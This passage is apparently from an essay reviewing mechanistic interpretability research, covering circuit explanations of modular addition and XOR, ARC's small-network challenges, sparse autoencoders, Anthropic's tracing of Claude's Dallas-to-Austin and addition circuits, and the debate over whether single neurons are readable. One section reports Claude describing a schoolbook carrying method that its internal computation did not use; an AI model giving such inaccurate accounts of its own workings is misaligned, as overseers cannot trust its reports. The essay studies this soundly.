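Sutter and colleagues then tried this on language models, using a task much like the one with Ann and Bob. With a powerful enough translation, untrained models with random weights passed every swap test, although they couldn't do the task. When the researchers allowed only weighted sums, the match came close to perfect only in a fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task. This makes the restriction look sensible, but there is evidence that models represent some things in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring the simpler translations.

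The theorem guarantees only that a matching translation exists, not that researchers could find it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on some names, it performed badly on others. Testing on new cases can therefore expose a false match, which fits Douglas's rule that an explanation should lead to new predictions. Such tests may still leave more than one explanation, and experiments on small networks have found several that fit the same network.

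### What this means for the expectation about tools

None of these results casts doubt on whether a mechanism exists. Rule 30 and the networks in the proofs are completely specified, but it can be difficult to find an account that is shorter or more meaningful than the full list of steps. The work by Sutter and colleagues, however, challenges the assumption that there is exactly one correct account at the level of algorithms.

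The results on irreducibility and compression make it unlikely that anyone will find a short explanation of a frontier model that covers every rare case and lets people predict everything an agent will do. Doctors don't have that kind of explanation for aspirin either. They can explain how it relieves pain, but they can't predict exactly how much it will help a particular patient. The mathematics doesn't rule out similarly modest explanations of language models.

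The results on circuits and translations matter most for the claim that people understand a mechanism by the time they rely on it. If finding a good explanation and checking that it is the right one are both slow, companies will probably keep releasing models before anyone has explained them, even if researchers could eventually do so.

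## Experiments on systems small enough to check

When researchers explain part of a large model, they usually have no correct answer to compare their explanation with. Small systems can supply one. Engineers know how an old computer chip works because they designed it, and some networks have so few possible inputs that a researcher can test an explanation on all of them. If a method fails on systems like these, people have little reason to trust it on a frontier model.

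### A chip that engineers already understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Others had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record everything that happened inside. They had the simulated chip start up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated each game as a behaviour, as if they were studying an animal's brain.

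The researchers disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. For 1,565 of the transistors, this made no difference, and for another 1,560, it stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two of the games. Transistors form small circuits for jobs such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs a circuit that the researchers have broken. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that some of the transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

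Other methods gave equally misleading results. Some transistors switched at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, even though they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions identified some connections correctly but missed others. Another method picked out the chip's clock signal, but Jonas and Kording learned little from this about how the chip processes information.

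Students of electrical engineering learn a much better explanation. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The unit that adds consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. None of the neuroscience methods produced an explanation like this. One reason is that starting a game involves many different operations, so a researcher can't tell which of them depend on a given transistor. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

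Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip, as AI researchers do to a network, but that wasn't enough to explain how the chip worked. They deliberately ran only games on it, because neuroscientists can't run custom programs on a brain. AI researchers, however, can give a network any input they like, or train a new one to do a single simple task.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too, so it hadn't just memorised its examples. The researchers then worked out its method from the weights.

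Addition modulo 12 works in a similar way on a clock face. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. Since 60° is 2 on the clock, 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores each number as a cosine and a sine, which give the number's position on the circle. It then combines the two positions using formulas from school trigonometry:

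cos 420° = cos 240° × cos 180° − sin 240° × sin 180° = (−0.5 × −1) − (−0.87 × 0) = 0.5

sin 420° = sin 240° × cos 180° + cos 240° × sin 180° = (−0.87 × −1) + (−0.5 × 0) = 0.87

These give the point at 60°. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by how close it is to that point on the circle. On the clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The network gives the highest-scoring answer, which is 2.

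With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are about 3 degrees apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once. On one of them, counting from 0 to 112 goes round 14 times, so neighbouring numbers are about 45 degrees apart. On the others, it goes round 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores a total of 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

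Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They found that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased, as the explanation implies.
- They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3 per cent, and accuracy didn't change.
- They removed the five circles' contributions to the output one at a time, and each removal did serious damage. Removing everything except the five made the loss *fall* by 70 per cent.
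- They blocked the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the five cosines and five sines to the output. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (about 4.73).

The explanation also let the researchers detect progress during training that could not be seen in the network's answers. The network learned its training examples early but got most other sums wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply, a delayed jump called grokking. By measuring how well the network did with only the five circles, the researchers found that the circular method had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400. This finding meets Douglas's demand that an explanation lead to something new.

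It was also an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians already knew the formulas, so the researchers could recognise them, and the network had only one task.

### A different way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a small change to the design and got a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained networks to add modulo 59. Some were standard transformers, in which attention controls how much information each position takes from the others. In the rest, the researchers changed attention so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight.

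The standard network they examined used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The altered one used a method they call the Pizza, which also puts numbers on circles but then takes the point halfway between them. For 8 and 6 on a clock face, the midpoint is in the direction of 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, or 60°, which is 2 again. For 1 and 1, the midpoint is at 30°, and doubling it also gives 60°. Midpoints for the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so each answer gets a pair of opposite slices.

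The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock method doesn't. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network using this method should be less confident about numbers that are far apart on the circle, and the altered network was. When the researchers isolated one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. That circle alone gave the right answer only 33 per cent of the time, but three circles together were right 91 per cent of the time, because they had different weak spots.

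Like the two programs that both print 5,050, the two networks both add perfectly, so Zhong and colleagues had to take measurements inside them to show the difference. They also gradually increased the role of attention from one network to the next and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock.

As far as anyone knows, many of Zhong and colleagues' networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza method. By the researchers' strict measure, only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and among deeper networks the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different solutions are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If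 so, whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different mechanisms depends on the level of description.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that even in the well-studied cases, earlier researchers knew what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other, so the explanation was missing an arrow, in Machamer and colleagues' terms. They filled this gap for Pizza networks by showing that each neuron in effect supplies one of the thin rectangles that students add up to estimate the area under a curve. The total area is close to the cosine that the network needs after doubling the angle.

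### 45,543 explanations of one network

The Clock and the Pizza explain different networks, but a single network can also have many explanations that all pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network that had just six neurons between its inputs and its output. The network computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

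People can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses and where.

The researchers tried every possible circuit in the network, running each one with everything else removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logical steps, such as "A or B", that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

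They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each algorithm's steps might happen. They tested each match by swapping activations between runs, as in the test with Ann and Bob. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total. Sutter and colleagues' theorem involves translations of unlimited complexity, but very simple ones were enough to cause the same problem here.

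When the researchers widened the networks' two hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. They found no network with exactly one explanation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

These numbers probably make the problem look worse than it is. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few on which an explanation could fail. Many of the circuits may also differ only in neurons that hardly matter. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But choosing only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation.

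Whether this matters depends on what someone wants an explanation for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be useful if it lets people predict and control the network, even if other explanations would work too. Physicists have two standard formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is easier. An engineer who wants to know how a model will behave after she changes one of its parts has a harder problem, because two explanations that fit every test so far may lead to different predictions about that change.

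### Where full explanations run out

Requiring a circuit to pass tests is a fairly low standard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, uses a much higher one. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

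The smallest of these that ARC describes has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explained it well enough to build a perfect version by hand. After this version reads both numbers, one neuron holds the first minus the second and the other holds the second minus the first, with any negative result replaced by zero. If the numbers are 3 and then 1, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network picks the second position. The trained version does almost the same thing, but two of its internal quantities that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,000. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate very close to the measured one.

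This calculation is an example of what ARC means by an explanation. An explanation should let someone work out how accurate a network is from its weights, without running it on examples. Running examples also works well. If a network is right 95 per cent of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs will usually give its accuracy to within about half a percentage point. ARC asks whether an estimate based on the network's structure can be at least as accurate as this kind of testing for the same amount of computing.

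To judge whether a network is fully understood, ARC also measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. For the ten-weight network, this was about 40 bits, as surprising as 40 coin tosses all coming up heads. ARC accepts this amount because training probably had to select the weights with about that much precision.

The results get worse quickly as the networks grow:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | How far ARC got |
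|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Full explanation |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Full explanation, more or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation |

The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others compare the latest number with the largest of some of the earlier ones. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time, but it needed 22 neurons. ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many connections, and small errors in the approximations add up.

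ARC's standard is stricter than most people's, which would let a locksmith explain a lock without calculating how often it jams. But ARC's account of the 432-weight network also falls short as an ordinary mechanistic explanation, since it covers fewer than a third of the neurons. Volunteers who took up ARC's challenge have since described more of the network's behaviour. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still called such models "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

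### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest another way to measure understanding. A person who understands a network should be able to prove that it works without checking every case, much as someone who understands why two even numbers add up to an even number doesn't need to try every pair.

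Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The mechanism turned out to be simple. The network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. Given 5, 60, 12 and 58, it pays about 12 times as much attention to 60 as to 58, and almost none to the other two, so it outputs 60.

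There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate the network is by running all of them. Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the mechanism to write shorter proofs. These are averages for three of their 102 types of proof:

| What the computer checks | Calculations needed | Accuracy the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
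| Only inputs with up to three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| The same, with much smaller numbers grouped together | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less calculation, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The third guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy, although the network is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Its simplified description leaves out details of the weights, so the proof has to assume that those details do as much harm as possible. In general, the closer a network came to the simplified description, the stronger the guarantee, so the method is a useful check on whether a short explanation is also true.

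The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors can build up. Suppose 100 planks are laid end to end, and each may be up to 1 millimetre too long or too short. In the worst case, the row is off by 100 millimetres. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the row is typically off by about 6 millimetres. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several parts of the network separately, the guarantee became worthless, even though the actual errors were small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, this would be a serious problem for large models, which have many more layers.

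### From small networks to large ones

Training small networks can produce algorithms that people can write down, and this doesn't seem limited to one network design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, adds using sines and cosines. The warnings from small systems also apply to language models. If disabling part of a model stops it from translating, that part may still not be specific to translation, just as no transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

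Checking every possible input isn't feasible for a language model. Nanda and colleagues could test all 12,769 sums, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible inputs that are just ten tokens long. A proof that a network is accurate also needs an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for the small tasks but not for most of what a language model does. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits.

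ARC argues that fully understanding its small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This seems right for full understanding, but most researchers want partial explanations of large models, and those don't have to wait. Large models might be easier to explain in one respect, because they do many things at once, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer competing explanations when a network performed several tasks. But they found more when the network was bigger, and nobody knows which effect is stronger in a frontier model.

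AI agents might take over much of the manual work. Researchers have built agents that design experiments on a network and revise their explanations based on the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested such a system and found that its explanations seemed to agree with those of human experts, but this agreement hid problems with judging them. Often nobody knows the correct explanation, and an agent's answers can vary a lot from one run to the next. An agent may also have read the experts' explanation during its training.

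ARC's networks avoid some of these problems because anyone can score an estimate of a network's accuracy without deciding whether an explanation sounds right. But there seems to be no public report of AI agents fully explaining the 432-weight network or any of the larger ones. In 2026 ARC launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. It encouraged entrants to use language models, which it describes as rapidly getting better at making progress on such problems. The contest covers networks with random weights because ARC finds trained ones hard "even for tiny models". ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* had already reported estimates for wide random networks that were more accurate than those obtained by running examples through the networks, but the method breaks down as networks get deeper.

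Even if an AI agent meets ARC's standard for a trained network, people may not understand how the network works, because the agent could produce a long calculation that gives the right accuracy but nobody can follow. ARC accepts this possibility and says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. Such a calculation could be very useful for estimating how often a model will fail, but it wouldn't satisfy even Weber's version of the expectation about tools.

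## How much of a full-size language model has been explained

ARC could say roughly what five of the 16 neurons in its 432-weight network do. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has about 1.3 million neurons. Even so, in October 2026 a researcher at the start-up Goodfire argued that about 90 per cent of the neurons in a language model of similar size have one main job that people can describe. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. The two estimates differ mostly because Hilton and the Goodfire researcher count different things as understanding.

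### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Olah's team studied the image network InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. Some neurons, such as the curve detectors, were easy to describe, but others seemed to make no sense. The most famous of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they appear to have several unrelated functions.

The leading explanation was superposition. On this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons records each concept as a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three topics, and uses these patterns:

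| Topic | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesdays | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a topic, a later part of the network multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that topic's pattern, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If a text mentions only cats, the stored numbers are 1 and 0. The check for cats gives 1. The checks for tax and Tuesdays both give −0.5, which becomes 0, so the network can tell the three topics apart with only two numbers.

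If the text mentions both cats and tax, the patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for cats and tax each give only 0.5. If it mentions all three topics, the patterns cancel and the network detects nothing. Superposition therefore works best for topics that rarely occur together. Someone who studied only the first number would see it rise for cats and fall for tax and Tuesdays, and would struggle to explain why.

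Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reports how well a person could explain each neuron in a small one-layer language model, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a much longer list of features. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the original activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. In the example above, a good autoencoder would turn the two stored numbers into three features. A person could then read the texts that activate each feature and label the features "cats", "tax" and "Tuesdays". Anthropic's autoencoder turned 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and the median feature scored 12.

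### What the autoencoders missed

The method also partly worked on commercial models. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging and one for music genres that express discontent. But he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

The features also left out much of what the model was using. Researchers can measure this by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's copy and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires replacing activations at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

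In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that hadn't appeared in the training examples. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to labelled examples, did better. The gap was largest on the unfamiliar requests, where a real understanding of the model should have helped most. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority. The probe evidently used information in the activations that the features had lost, though one task doesn't prove that the features were wrong.

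Autoencoders and several other methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A list of convincing features is therefore weak evidence unless the same method does clearly worse on an untrained network.

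### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't show how they work together. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace the model's neurons with about 30 million features that were easier to read. They could then diagram which features affected which for a given prompt.

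In one example, Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed two steps leading to this answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" likely. A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin, so Claude apparently reasoned through Texas and recalled a memorised link between the two cities at the same time.

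The researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features and adding the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". When they added features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople". This fully qualifies as a mechanistic explanation, and it correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers changed one of the parts.

The researchers also studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. They plotted how active each feature was for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and found two main paths. One path estimated the answer at around 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which was Claude's answer. Some of the same last-digit features were active when Claude worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number, so the model seems to have learned a general method and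 reused it.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The diagram showed nothing like this. This is probably because Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the sum, since those explanations don't cover what works inside a neural network. So asking a model how it works is no substitute for looking inside it, even when the question is easy and the model has no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

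The researchers wrote that their diagrams of Claude's computation gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction doesn't measure how much of the model they understood, because they chose the prompts themselves, most were short, and even the good diagrams captured only a small part of what Claude was doing. The diagrams also took the model's attention as given. They could show that information moved from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, for example, but not why the model moved that information rather than something else.

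### The record in 2025

Hendrycks and Hiscott complained in the same year that years of mechanistic research had produced very little, and some of the evidence supported them. One example was DeepMind's result with autoencoders. An earlier one was a 2023 DeepMind study of how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The researchers found the components that pass the correct letter to the output and concluded that these components partly track an answer's place in the list. But when the researchers replaced the letters A to D with random ones, this tracking explained only part of what the components did.

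Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a small network adds numbers on a circle, was part of DeepMind's interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Nanda and his colleagues, describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe, with regular tests of whether its methods were helping.

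This partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view, although Nanda's team continued to study the inside of models. I would give the Dallas and addition circuits more weight than Hendrycks and Hiscott's summary does, because they show that the approach can work on a commercial model. But correctly explaining how Claude answered two short prompts did not make it safer, and Anthropic's team could not yet produce such explanations reliably.

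### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata worked with Olah on the original study of InceptionV1, and for years he accepted that superposition made its neurons unreadable. In October 2026 he publicly changed his mind, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence and that researchers can mostly study a network's own neurons without untangling them first.

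Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. If so, the neuron always detected one feature, and researchers described it at the wrong level by listing the objects in the pictures instead of looking at the shapes.

Cammarata's second example is the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. He and Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature as a pattern across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Superposition requires something that recovers the feature, like the checks for cats and tax in the example above, but Cammarata went back and found that no later neuron reads the pattern. He also knows of no other published circuit with the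 structure superposition requires.

He then retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with some now-standard changes to the architecture that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Hardly any neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, while he found 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. This suggests that the original's neurons were hard to interpret because the network was poorly designed, rather than because it had too few neurons.

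Cammarata also trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the explanation, the smallest networks should instead have packed the most unrelated things into each neuron. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) notes two more findings from the essay: layers with very few neurons stayed readable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

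The size experiment is the best evidence in the essay, because the two theories predict different results and the result matched Cammarata's. But it is evidence about image networks, and Cammarata mostly decided which neurons made sense himself.

### What "90 per cent" counts

For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts the two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so if these figures hold for the whole model, between 65,000 and 130,000 poles are still unexplained.

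In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the change since then to better tools, newer models and what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first detects one thing and later detects related things too. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then also responded to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the final neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic.

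The 90 per cent figure depends on whether the auditor counts a neuron's weak responses. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If those responses count, the neuron has several related functions rather than one. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide.

My main doubt about the audit is that a person who wants to find a connection between two topics usually can. Cats and cars share a V shape, but an ingenious person could probably connect cats and tax too. Besides sounding right, a label should let people predict something about the neuron that they didn't already know.

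### Three tests of the labels

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, tried to test labels in this way in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its neurons belong to groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

The researchers first tested how many neurons matter for each token. They switched off the least active 92.2 per cent of neurons in the experts chosen for that token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would give the correct token about 6 per cent less probability on average.

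A slight rise in loss can undo a lot of training when a model is already good, as Bushnaq pointed out about autoencoders. By a formula that DeepMind published in 2022, going from 2.00 to 2.06 is roughly like training with a third of the computing power. The formula comes from other models and other data, but the estimate suggests that the weak activations contribute to the model's performance. It is still impressive that the loss rose so little when the model was using fewer than a tenth of those neurons.

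In the second test, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a separate model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The model was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison was with random text. This is a fairly easy test. One of the neurons responds to Colorado, for example, and most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. Telling a passage about Colorado from one about Utah would be harder.

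For the third test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then used the description to guess how strongly the neuron would have fired on each token, and put those guesses in its place. On text where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. Some of the damage may not have been repairable. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and 8 were repairable, the guesses would have repaired about 5.8.

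I find this third test the most informative, because the guesses had to be good enough for the rest of the model to run on. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which they would be unlikely to manage with a vague or mistaken description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

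Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it sells interpretability tools. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has also discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. So it matters that researchers elsewhere have found some of the same things.

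*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

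Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually not as well as a trained classifier. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Examining neurons also helped show that most of the techniques tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge without removing it, which a company relying on such a technique would want to know. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly have complained in 2025 that there were few practical results like this one.

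### More labels to read in every larger model

Many researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. Christopher Potts, who had defended interpretability research against sceptics the year before, called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's report. Nanda called the work interesting but said it didn't change the big picture much. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he objected that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Hilton gave his figure of less than 0.01 per cent when he objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

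In October, when the audit was preliminary, it was reasonable to call the language-model part of the essay "a hunch". That seems less fair since Tigges and colleagues published their tests in November. Nanda's and Hilton's objections are harder to answer with more tests of single neurons, because they concern what people can do with the labels.

A study from late November makes the difficulty concrete. The researchers who post as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within it. They tested 23 open models. In the four families of ordinary models, those without experts, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed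 went up:

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

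Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, reading the labels of the 286,000 neurons involved in choosing one token would take more than three days at one label a second. The reader would then know what each neuron was responding to, but would still have to work out how they combined.

The number probably overstates the problem for narrower questions. It covers everything the model needs to keep its predictions almost as good as before, including grammar, punctuation and tone. Explaining why it chose "Austin" over "Houston" may involve far fewer neurons. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, showed in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and accurate.

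They also found that Goodfire's test had left out some neurons. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has a shared expert that is active for every token, and the test hadn't switched off any of its neurons. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 per cent were enough, so the original finding holds up in a weaker form.

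Another objection concerns the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests running the same tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. People most need explanations in these cases, because this is where models surprise them. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether people learn more from it than from reading the prompt. The Texas features in the Dallas circuit meet this standard because the word "Texas" wasn't in the prompt, but a Colorado neuron that fires on a text about Colorado doesn't.

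### How 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both be right

Imagine a staff directory that gives the job titles of 90 per cent of the people at a large company. An outsider could learn a lot from it, such as whom to ask about pensions, but not why the company closed a factory last year. For that she would need to know who told what to whom, and whose opinion mattered. She could know what 90 per cent of the staff did and still understand almost none of the company's decisions.

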